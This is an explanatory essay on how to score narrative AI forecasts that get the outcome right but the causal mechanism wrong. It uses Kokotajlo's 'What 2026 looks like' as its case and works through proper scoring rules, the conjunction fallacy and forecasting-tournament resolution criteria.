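# Scoring narrative AI scenarios that get the outcome right and the cause wrong

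## What a scenario predicts and how it can be right or wrong

A narrative scenario is a story about the future that gives dates for events and in which each step leads to the next. Armed forces and companies have long used such stories for planning, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now write them to forecast. A scenario predicts both an outcome and how it will come about, and it can be right about the first but wrong about the second. People disagree about how much credit the author should get when this happens. This matters because readers look at how old scenarios turned out when they decide whether to believe new ones.

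### Agents without Diplomacy

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, started with 2022 and wrote each later year by taking the previous ones as given. He admitted that he had to make a lot of it up.

In his version of 2024, language models (programs that learn to predict text) make amusing chatbots but can't reliably get things done. They write notes to themselves, lose track of what they were doing and end up writing gibberish. Developers find a solution in 2025 by working on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. They build a large language model into a bigger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error against a score.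 They also have it play large numbers of people, so that it doesn't just learn to beat other AIs. It reaches the level of human experts. In 2026 developers train bigger models on more games, and the technique they worked out for Diplomacy leads to AI assistants that can do "serious economic tasks".

The assistants arrived roughly on time. Agents, programs that use a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, went on sale in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded, cites OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which by September was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Unlike the coding agents, the general-purpose agents struggled to find users at first.

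Diplomacy played no part in the training that produced these agents. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers how the training works. This wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1, which learned on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Labs then widened the range of tasks. A model might get a code repository with a failing test and be scored on making the test pass, or get a copy of Airbnb's website and be scored on finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates. For the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's old essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted the agents correctly, but he called the Diplomacy path "totally wrong".

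An AI that played Diplomacy well did appear. Meta's Cicero came out in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, though Kokotajlo recalls that it held its own only against people who didn't know they were facing a machine. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he noted that this had come faster than he expected and in a "less generalizeable way". The Diplomacy player and the useful agent both arrived, but the story was wrong about the link between them. A grader who checks each event separately would pass the agents, pass Diplomacy with a mark off for the date, and miss the error about the link.

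### Outcome, mechanism, trigger, driver

The *outcome* is the end state or event that a scenario predicts, stated without its cause. Here it is useful AI agents by 2026. The *mechanism* is the causal path that is supposed to produce the outcome. Here, reinforcement learning on games is supposed to give language models a general ability to act that carries over to errands and office work. A scenario has a *mechanism miss* when the outcome occurs by some other path.

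A *trigger* is the event that sets a mechanism going at a particular time. Kokotajlo's essay made the trigger a Diplomacy breakthrough in 2025, but the actual trigger was o1. A *driver* is a lasting pressure towards an outcome, through whatever route is available. The essay describes several drivers. By 2025, better algorithms and data have cut the computing needed to train a giant model tenfold since 2020, and better hardware has cut the price of that computing tenfold, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million. Investors are investing heavily, and from 2022 onwards people want a program that can do things for them when told to, such as buying a USB stick.

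Kokotajlo later described such trends as the skeleton of the essay and the story as "flesh on those bones". That is probably why agents arrived when the essay predicted, but not through the history it described. If games don't teach a model to act, developers will use the same money and chips to look for something that does.

### Numbers, projections and stories

A *probability forecast* assigns a probability to an event without specifying how it will happen, so it contains no mechanism that could be wrong. For example, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, within the year. He lists this among the forecasts that proved too slow.

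Kokotajlo also gives bare probabilities. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil around 20%, to an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development, so even this forecast specifies part of the mechanism. If such AIs arrived by slow, ordinary steps, the two men could disagree about whose forecast was better.

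A *conditional projection* describes what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not those assumptions hold. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) *AR6 WGIII Annex I* distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions that "may or may not be realised". For example, a climate model run on very high emissions is used to estimate how much warming those emissions would cause. If the world then emits less, the projection hasn't failed, because it hasn't been tested.

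The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description built on consistent assumptions about driving forces, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". AI scenario writers mostly want more than that. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write that their goal in *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, is "predictive accuracy". Writers of such scenarios offer them as best guesses, so the scenarios can be graded, but the writers don't believe everything in them. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He still thinks it is worth writing one, because writing out every step exposes plot holes, and because people who talk past each other in abstractions can point to the part of a story they reject.

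A narrative scenario also makes a stronger claim than a conditional forecast, because its earlier steps are meant to help cause the later ones. Alexander gives the example that the American economy may be more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues into the next year. The conditional would be true even though the Democrats had not caused the bad economy. Similarly, a forecaster could have said in 2021 that if an AI masters Diplomacy by 2025, useful agents will probably exist by 2026. That would have been a sensible forecast, since fast progress makes both more likely. Kokotajlo made the stronger claim that the agents would use the technology from the game, and that claim was wrong.

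### Four possible results

With the outcome and the mechanism each right or wrong, there are four results. Kokotajlo's essay supplies an example of every one.

| | Mechanism right | Mechanism wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome right** | Models keep improving once sheer size is no longer the main lever, because developers let them work longer before answering. | Useful agents arrive, but from training on code, mathematics and web research instead of Diplomacy. |
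| **Outcome wrong** | Chip makers respond to the shortage by building factories, but the shortage does not ease in 2024. | AI-run censorship and propaganda do not split the internet into separate ideological territories. |

The chip example is the least clear-cut. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent grading of the essay's first three years, counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Three looked able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. The industry was doing what Kokotajlo predicted, but too slowly to produce the result he described. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which forecast powerful AI from the growth of computing, is a better-known case where the mechanism was sound but the date looks wrong.

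The bottom right cell also needs a caveat. Kokotajlo concedes that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he told Collier he has "huge error bars" because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Mechanisms are often harder to observe than outcomes. For example, anyone can see whether AI agents exist, but the companies that build them keep some of how they train them to act secret.

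### Wrong date, wrong size, wrong name

Many errors in a scenario concern something other than the mechanism, such as timing. Kokotajlo put the chip battle between the United States and China and its export controls in 2024, but *Introducing AI 2027* dates the American restrictions to late 2022.

Other errors are about how much AI will improve by a given date. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecast from March 2025. He expected four sources of progress to keep working, and all four have so far, but his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

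A scenario can also name the wrong actor. In the essay, Mormons create a conservative alternative to the mainstream internet. In fact, the American right got its new platforms from Donald Trump, who created Truth Social, and Elon Musk, who bought Twitter. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoided this kind of error in *AI 2027* by inventing a company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever firm is in the lead.

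An error of detail can be told apart from a mechanism miss by correcting it and seeing how much of the story has to change. Hardly anything after the export controls needs rewriting if they are moved to 2022. Removing games from the training, however, takes away the story's explanation for its 2026 AI companions, which can play video games with you and chat intelligently about them because they trained on games. No such product became a staple of AI assistants. Kokotajlo told Collier this was because video games require a model to process an enormous amount of imagery, at great expense, for little extra revenue. When a reader of *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* asked him what he would change in his predictions for 2025 and 2026, he first said he would put less emphasis on games, both as a product and as a training ground.

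A wrong mechanism tends to imply other events besides the headline outcome, and some of them don't happen. Timing can also show that the mechanism is wrong. If mastering Diplomacy were the trigger for useful agents, they should have appeared soon after Cicero arrived in 2022, but they didn't.

### The level of description

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what the mechanism was. Consider some ways of stating it, from loose to exact:

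- Developers train language models by reinforcement learning until they can act. That is a hit, and in 2021 a good one.
- The game-playing AI of the 2010s merges with language models. Kokotajlo gives himself half of this. The two lines of research did combine, he told Collier, "but not in that way".
- Developers train language models on games. This is a miss, unless "game" is read very loosely. Barber and Denain describe a training environment as a set of actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, with a grader that scores each attempt. Chess fits that description. So does a spreadsheet exercise.
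- Developers train language models on Diplomacy. A plain miss.

The facts are the same on every line, and only the wording of the prediction changes. A grader who chooses the wording after seeing what happened can therefore give any mark. One who wants the prediction to pass can move up the list until it does, and one who wants it to fail can add detail until it does, which is always possible with a story this specific.

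People can replace a specific prediction with a more general one in good faith when they grade it. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted coding agents that would take instructions through Slack and Teams. The AI Futures Project later found no especially heavy use of either, but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. That judgment is reasonable, but it credits a more general claim than the original, and the group was grading its own work. Kokotajlo has joked about the temptation to do this. Under *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, he wrote that the Mormon internet "totally didn't happen", but that with Musk's Twitter and Truth Social "maybe things are basically on track lol". He then noted that Twitter still has plenty of leftists. Collier later raised a better objection, which was that the essay attributes the internet's split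 to advances in AI, and Musk didn't need those to buy Twitter. Even if the internet had divided completely this way, the prediction would still have been a mechanism miss.

The most defensible level of generality for judging the Diplomacy case is the one the author's next step depends on. Kokotajlo says he picked Diplomacy because it seemed like something a language model could learn to play, so it would be petty to mark him wrong over that particular game. But the 2026 chapter needs games of some sort, both for the companions and for the way skills build up from one game to the next. At that level, the prediction still missed. Other readers could reasonably choose a different level, and nobody fixed one in 2021. As a safeguard, Kokotajlo instead asked that anyone who wanted to hold the story's errors against him produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021.

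### Three questions a grade may answer

Much of the disagreement over levels comes from people wanting different things from a grade. The simplest question is whether the forecast was accurate. To answer it, the grader needs a list of claims and a record of events. The Diplomacy link then counts as one wrong claim among many, most of which are unrelated to it.

Someone deciding whether to believe *AI 2027* wants to know whether the author understands the system. The mechanism matters more here, because a right answer reached by a wrong route may not repeat. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his record should move her towards trusting the newer and stranger story, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". It also helps to ask which parts of the system the author understands. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical claims in Kokotajlo's earlier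 essay held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The prediction of agents counts as a technical success, even though the essay was wrong about how they would be trained. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that reason in notes to themselves, then agents.

Whether acting on the forecast would have helped depends on whether the action required the predicted mechanism to be right. An official who read the essay in 2021 and believed it could have drafted rules for software that can spend money and send messages on a user's behalf, and had them ready in 2025 without relying on the mechanism. Another official who believed the same essay might have watched for the trigger instead, warned about Cicero in 2022, seen nothing come of it, and been watching the wrong laboratories when a model trained on mathematics problems started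 the real change.

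## What scoring rules reward when a story is only partly right

Kokotajlo's essay was right about the agents and wrong about their training. Quantifying that requires a *scoring rule*, a formula that computes a score from a forecast and what then happened. Statisticians and weather forecasters have worked on such rules since the 1950s. The standard ones score probabilities, so a scenario's author has to supply probabilities before anyone can apply the rules.

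### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event 60% gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecaster gets log 0.6 = −0.51 if the event happens and log 0.4 = −0.92 if it doesn't. A perfect log score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below it.

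Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is easy to invent a rule that sounds fair but isn't proper. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will come up six. A forecaster who gives the true chance, about 17%, averages 0.72 points a roll, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

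For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why honesty pays. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the rest is zero only when q equals p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly proper* when only the honest report gets the best expected score. If another report can tie with it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

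The log score and the Brier score can disagree when more than two results are possible. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives a Brazilian win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. Another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster does better on the log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result. The first does better on the Brier score, which penalizes the second for putting 45% on a draw. MacKay finds this penalty unfair. For scenarios, the question is whether authors should lose points for how they spread their beliefs over paths that history didn't take.

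### Scoring the outcome alone

The easiest way to grade a scenario is to score only the probability it gave the outcome. Two authors who both gave useful agents a 60% chance then get the same log score, −0.51, even if one expected the agents to come from board games and the other from code.

This score is proper but not strictly proper. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, describe many scores of this type. Squared error, for example, depends only on a forecast's average, so two forecasts with the same average tie however much they differ otherwise. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper rule remains proper if the grader first simplifies the forecast and the observation in the same way. However, the details removed by the simplification don't affect the score. If a scenario's score depends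 only on the outcome, its author has no incentive to lie about the mechanism or to think about it.

### Splitting the score

An author with views about the mechanism can divide the outcome's probability among several routes. The probability that agents arrive by a particular route is the probability that they arrive at all, times the probability of that route given that they arrive. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

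log P(outcome, mechanism) = log P(outcome) + log P(mechanism | outcome)

Under the log score, the total is the sum of a mark for the outcome, log P(outcome), and a mark for the mechanism, log P(mechanism | outcome), where the bar means "given". The grader doesn't have to decide how to weight them. MacKay notes that the log score is the only scoring rule that is consistent with conditional probability.

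Nobody can list every mechanism in advance, so a forecast needs a *catch-all*, the probability reserved for mechanisms that aren't on the list. Suppose that in 2021 three forecasters, A, B and C, considered whether useful agents would exist by 2026. Their shared list of mechanisms included training on games but omitted training on code and mathematics, which turned out to be how the agents arrived.

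| Forecaster | P(outcome) | P(catch-all given outcome) | Outcome mark | Mechanism mark | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.51 | −2.30 | −2.81 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −1.71 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.20 | −0.51 | −1.71 |

A and B tie on the outcome, but the joint score separates them because A was surer that the list contained the right route. The joint score also creates a tie between B and C, who each gave 18% to what happened. B expected agents and thought they would probably come by a listed route. C doubted that agents would come, but suspected that if they did, it would be by an unlisted route. An official deciding whether to draft rules for agents should have listened to B. One choosing which laboratories to watch would have learned more from C, who at least warned that the list was poor. The joint score of −1.71 doesn't show this difference, so a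 grader has to report both parts of the score.

If the agents hadn't arrived, A and B would have scored −0.92 and C −0.36, and none of them would have received a mechanism mark. The whole scheme is still proper because "no agents" is one more possible result alongside the routes.

The Brier score doesn't split this way. If the listed mechanisms are treated as a single category, B has 0.18 on the catch-all, 0.42 on the list and 0.40 on no agents, for a penalty of 0.82² + 0.42² + 0.40² = 1.01. C has 0.18, 0.12 and 0.70, for a penalty of 1.18. Both gave the same probability to what happened, but C's penalty is higher because C put more of the remainder in one category. If B's 0.42 covers two listed mechanisms equally and the grader counts them separately, B's penalty drops to 0.92, although B's beliefs haven't changed. The log score is better for dividing credit between outcome and mechanism.

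Giving each step of a story its own logarithmic score means nobody has to pick one level of detail at which to call the whole story a hit or a miss. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to agents arriving, 0.8 to reinforcement learning being the method if they do, and 0.1 to code and mathematics being the training tasks if it is. If all three turn out to be true, the scores are −0.51, −0.22 and −2.30. The forecaster gets credit for reinforcement learning and a large penalty for the choice of tasks. Each extra step can only lower the total, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same steps.

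### An empty catch-all

An author who is certain that the list is complete gives the catch-all a probability of zero. If the outcome then happens by another route, the mechanism mark is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The author's average stays at minus infinity, however confident they were about the outcome and however well they score later. This is severe, but the author had ruled out what happened as impossible. MacKay mentions *Cromwell's rule*, which forbids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

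Metaculus avoids the infinite penalty by accepting only yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. With a floor of 0.1% on the catch-all, an author who gave the outcome 0.6 would score −0.51 − 6.91 = −7.42. With a floor of 1%, the total would be −5.12. In both cases, most of the penalty comes from the floor. The Brier score is bounded, so it needs no floor, but it also penalizes an author who ruled out the truth less than the log score does.

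The catch-all can also be too generous. A forecaster who lists no routes puts every outcome in the catch-all and gets a perfect mechanism mark whatever happens. So everyone has to use the same list. If one forecaster lists three routes and another lists ten, their catch-alls cover different events and their mechanism marks aren't comparable. Someone also has to decide in advance what would count as each route, much as tournaments write resolution criteria.

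Even on a shared list, a hit on the catch-all is a modest achievement. C foresaw a surprise, but not that it would be training on code and mathematics. That shows a good sense of how little people knew in 2021, but no special knowledge of how to train an AI.

### Half marks

Most scenarios come without probabilities, and some graders of AI scenarios give partial marks instead. Suppose a story earns 1 if the outcome and the mechanism are both right, 0.5 if only the outcome is right, and 0 if the outcome fails. This looks fair, but consider an author who thinks the outcome is 60% likely. By predicting the outcome and nothing else, the author expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Now the author adds a mechanism that has, in the author's own view, a 20% chance of being the route if the outcome occurs. The expected mark becomes

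0.6 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.36

Adding the mechanism raises the expected mark, even though the full story has only a 12% chance of being true, against 60% for the outcome alone. Any mechanism with a chance above zero has this effect. The best strategy is always to state the most likely mechanism without hedging, so an author who is 20% sure of it will write the same thing as one who is 90% sure.

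Giving half a mark for the right outcome and half for the right mechanism is flawed because authors lose nothing by naming a wrong mechanism. If a wrong mechanism forfeited the half mark for the outcome, authors would gain on average from naming one only when they thought it more than 50% likely. But an author with the right outcome and the wrong mechanism would then score no better than one whose outcome never happened. Under the log score, an author who thinks a mechanism is 20% likely can give it 20% and leave 80% for the alternatives, and would expect a lower score from claiming more confidence.

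Readers err in the same direction when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The judgment can't be right, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which that one happens.

In April 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Their average was 3.1%, even though an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood.

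Professionals did the same. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year at 0.47%.

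Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would be quite likely if Russia invaded Poland, and that high probability raises people's estimate of both happening. In another experiment that supports this, they described a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. In this version, 58% of people chose the longer description, but only 29% did when the heart attack belonged to one man and the age to another, unrelated man. They also concluded, from problems about crimes and motives, that adding a cause raises the estimate most when the cause is plausible but wouldn't have occurred to the reader unprompted. A breakthrough at Diplomacy that leads to useful assistants fits that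 description well.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. The analysts who read about Poland had just heard of a way for relations to break down that the others may not have thought of, so the others' estimate of 0.14% was perhaps too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. That is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the outcome after reading a story, but the whole story is still no more probable than its ending. A grader who gives half marks rewards the same detail that already makes readers too confident.

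### Near misses

Partial credit is appealing because some wrong guesses are closer than others. Training agents on games was the wrong guess, but it was nearer to what the labs did than, for example, having models copy recordings of office workers would have been. The Brier and log scores don't measure this closeness. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the manual for the scoringrules software package, gives an example with three ordered categories, where the third happens. A forecaster who was certain of the first category gets the same score as one who was certain of the second.

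The *ranked probability score* penalizes near misses less than distant ones when the possible outcomes have an order, as dates do. Suppose an event happens in 2026, and one person was certain of 2024 and another of 2025. For each year, the grader calculates the Brier penalty for the probability each person gave that the event would happen by then, and then adds up each person's penalties. The first person was wrong about "by 2024" and "by 2025" and gets a penalty of 2, while the second was wrong only about "by 2025" and gets a penalty of 1. Since each penalty is a Brier score, the sum is proper.

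Mechanisms don't come in an order. For them a grader can use the *energy score*, or strictly speaking its general form, the kernel score, which needs only a distance between each pair of mechanisms:

penalty = average distance from forecast to truth − ½ × average distance within the forecast

The average distance from forecast to truth is the sum of each mechanism's distance from the one that happened, weighted by the probability the forecaster gave it. The average distance within the forecast is the expected distance between two mechanisms drawn independently from the forecaster's probabilities. This second average is large when the forecaster has spread probability over very different mechanisms.

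Suppose AI agents could come from any of three mechanisms: reinforcement learning on games, reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, or copying office workers. Before the event, the grader sets the distance between the two kinds of reinforcement learning at 1 and the distance from either of them to copying at 2. The agents turn out to come from reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. Forecaster D had assigned probabilities of 0.7 to games, 0.1 to code and mathematics, and 0.2 to copying. Forecaster E had assigned 0.2 to games, 0.1 to code and mathematics, and 0.7 to copying.

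| | Log score | Brier penalty | Distance to truth | Half the distance within | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (mostly games) | −2.30 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| E (mostly copying) | −2.30 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 0.44 | 1.16 |

D and E tie on the log and Brier scores. D does better on the energy score because it put most of its probability on the wrong scenario that was closer to what happened.

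The subtraction gives forecasters a reason to report their real beliefs. Without it, D would expect a penalty of 0.78 for an honest report and only 0.50 for falsely claiming to be certain of games. With it, the expected penalty for the honest report falls to 0.39, while the penalty for the false claim stays at 0.50. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the rule is proper whenever the distances form a negative definite kernel, which means they behave like squared straight-line distances between points in space. Three mechanisms meet this condition as long as no distance is greater than the sum of the other two. Longer lists need checking, because a set of distances that looks sensible can fail.

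If the grader sets every distance to 2, the energy score becomes the Brier score exactly. Using the Brier score therefore means treating all wrong mechanisms as equally wrong. Any other choice of distances is a judgment about AI, which the grader has to make before the event.

A mechanism can also be a link between two dated events, and Pic and colleagues describe a score that captures part of that link, the *variogram score*. In its simplest form, it squares the difference between the gap the forecaster expected between two events and the gap that occurred. Kokotajlo's story put one year between the Diplomacy player and useful assistants, but the actual gap was three years, so the penalty is (1 − 3)² = 4. A story that placed both events two years too late but three years apart would have received no penalty, which suits a reader who cares more about how events connect than about when they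 happen. But the score doesn't test what caused the gap, so someone could have predicted three years and been just as wrong about what the labs would learn from Diplomacy.

### Misplaced storms

Weather forecasters ran into the near-miss problem long ago. If a storm hits the fourth square in a row on a map and the forecast put it in the fifth, squared error adds 1 for the missed storm and 1 for the false alarm, for a total error of 2. A forecast of clear skies everywhere has an error of only 1. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*, and it makes sharp, detailed forecasts look worse than blurry ones.

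*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI weather models trained on squared error learn to smooth their forecasts. If a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the real weather, it minimises its squared error by making its swings half as large as the real ones. The paper's formula then gives an error of 0.75, against 1 for forecasts with swings of natural size. GraphCast, a leading AI model, predicted winter storm Eunice three and a half days ahead in February 2022 but made it too weak and too smooth. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a penalty that separates the strength of weather features from how well they line up with the real ones, which improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km.

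Errors in small weather features incur the largest penalties. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, estimates that the penalty for a 50 km error is about 1,600 times as large for a thunderstorm system as for a wave that spans a continent.

A grader who scores a scenario event by event can impose the same double penalty. Kokotajlo predicted a Diplomacy breakthrough in 2025, but it came in 2022, so he loses one mark for the breakthrough that didn't happen in 2025 and another for missing the one in 2022. An author who had written only that AI would get better at games would have lost neither mark. If readers grade this way, authors will learn to write vaguely, and they will first drop the dated, specific claims that make a scenario worth arguing with.

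To get round the double penalty, meteorologists developed *neighbourhood* methods. Pic and colleagues describe how the grader smooths both the forecast and the observations over a chosen area, for instance by averaging, and then compares the two. A storm in the next square no longer counts as a miss. If the comparison uses a proper rule, the whole procedure can be proper too. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a cruder version that isn't proper, in which the score is the total probability a forecaster placed near the observed value. Like the die-rolling rule, it gives forecasters a reason to put all their probability on the spot they favour.

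For a scenario, the neighbourhood might be a year on either side of a date, or "some kind of game" in place of Diplomacy. The grader rewrites both the story and the record at that coarser level before scoring them. Differences within the neighbourhood then don't affect the score, so its size matters a great deal. On a map, the size is measured in kilometres, but for mechanisms people have to agree on it in advance.

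### Dates that haven't arrived yet

Many scenarios run years ahead, and readers want to grade them before they are over. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that the natural method, checking how close the dates were for the predicted events that have happened, is badly flawed.

The three, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, simulated 10,000 products that fail after varying numbers of months, and five forecasters who predict when each product will fail. The best forecaster makes full use of good information. Another has the same information but systematically predicts failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the three scored only the forecasts for those products, the forecaster with the early bias got a penalty of 0.237, better than the best forecaster's 0.315. Events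 that have already happened are disproportionately early ones, so forecasters who predict that everything will happen soon score well on them. Anyone who checks an AI scenario by listing the predictions that have come true so far is making the same selection.

The proposed remedy is to choose a cut-off date, treat every later date, in the forecast and in reality, as if it were the cut-off, and then apply a continuous version of the ranked probability score. In a simple yearly version, suppose the cut-off is the end of 2026 and the event hasn't happened. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2025 and 50% by the end of 2026 gets a penalty of 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. Someone who said 10% and 20% gets 0.05, and a story that said the event would certainly happen in 2025 gets 2. Their predictions for 2027 don't affect the score. In the simulation, with a cut-off at six months,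 the best forecaster's penalty was 0.232 and the early forecaster's was 0.275.

The method also works when the event may never happen, since "never" counts as later than the cut-off. It doesn't work for a forecaster's *average* expected date. Two people can agree about every year up to the cut-off but disagree about the decades after it, so their averages will differ even though nothing that has happened by the cut-off can distinguish their forecasts. Medians can be scored, so an author who wants an interim grade should give the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

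Interim rankings of imperfect forecasters can also reverse. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who always predicted late beat a less-informed one without that bias at a six-month cut-off, 0.380 to 0.440, but lost at twelve months, 0.943 to 0.920. A scenario that looks better than its rival in 2026 may not look better in 2030.

Scorers can mark the mechanism only after the outcome occurs. Because some mechanisms are faster than others, the forecaster should say how likely each one is if the outcome arrives by the cut-off. For example, if AI agents could come quickly from code or slowly from copying people, those that exist by an early date will mostly have come from code.

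### Asking the author

All these rules need probabilities, which a story doesn't contain. A narrative scenario describes one path, and a grader who treats every step as certain will give it a log score of minus infinity at the first error. Authors plainly don't mean that every step is certain, but a reader can't tell from the text whether Kokotajlo gave the Diplomacy route a 5% or 50% chance. That difference alone could change his log score by more than two points.

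Someone therefore has to ask the scenario's author for the probability that the outcome occurs by a set date, and for the probability of each mechanism on a shared list if the outcome occurs, with some probability left for a catch-all. If near misses are to count, the same sheet also has to include the distances between mechanisms.

A proper rule also keeps authors honest only if they care about the score itself. MacKay once led his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament with a few games to go, and to protect his lead he switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when only the top scorer wins, a forecaster who is far better than the rest can gain by hedging like this, however many questions there are. Forecasters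 who are behind gain by exaggerating. Scenario writers compete for attention, and one spectacular hit can attract more of it than a good average, so most of them are tempted to exaggerate.

The numbers also have to be recorded before the event. If Kokotajlo now tried to recall how likely the Diplomacy route seemed to him in 2021, he would be answering with the knowledge that it failed.

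## How forecasting tournaments settle questions and judge reasons

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities before the event, so nobody has to recall them afterwards. The organizers post a question, people submit probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and the organizers score them once the answer is known. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the best-known tournament, which covered world politics and ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, called its best forecasters superforecasters. The political scientist Philip Tetlock helped lead the project. The project's public successor is the website Good Judgment Open, and Metaculus works in much the same way.

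A Metaculus score depends on the forecaster's probabilities and the question's answer, not on the forecaster's reasons. Getting the mechanism wrong therefore doesn't lower the score unless the mechanism is part of the question.

### Questions a clairvoyant could answer

Tournaments settle each question using its *resolution criteria*, rules written in advance that decide between Yes and No. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a writer has to define every term, choose an authoritative source where possible, and plan for the possibility that the source stops publishing. Every question should also pass Tetlock's *clairvoyance test*. It should be clear enough that someone who can see the future perfectly, but can't ask the writer what a word meant, could say for certain whether the event happened.

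Even a clairvoyant would struggle to answer "Will the US decline as a world power?" or "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" The second question is unclear because governments now rarely declare war and prefer terms such as "special military operations". Metaculus advises writers to replace a theme like American decline with several questions that a clairvoyant could answer, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

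Most steps in a narrative scenario would also fail the test. Kokotajlo's essay has AI assistants doing "serious economic tasks" in 2026, and a clairvoyant would need to know which tasks and how reliably. Even wording that looks careful can turn out to be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research group, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from animal cells for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to decide.

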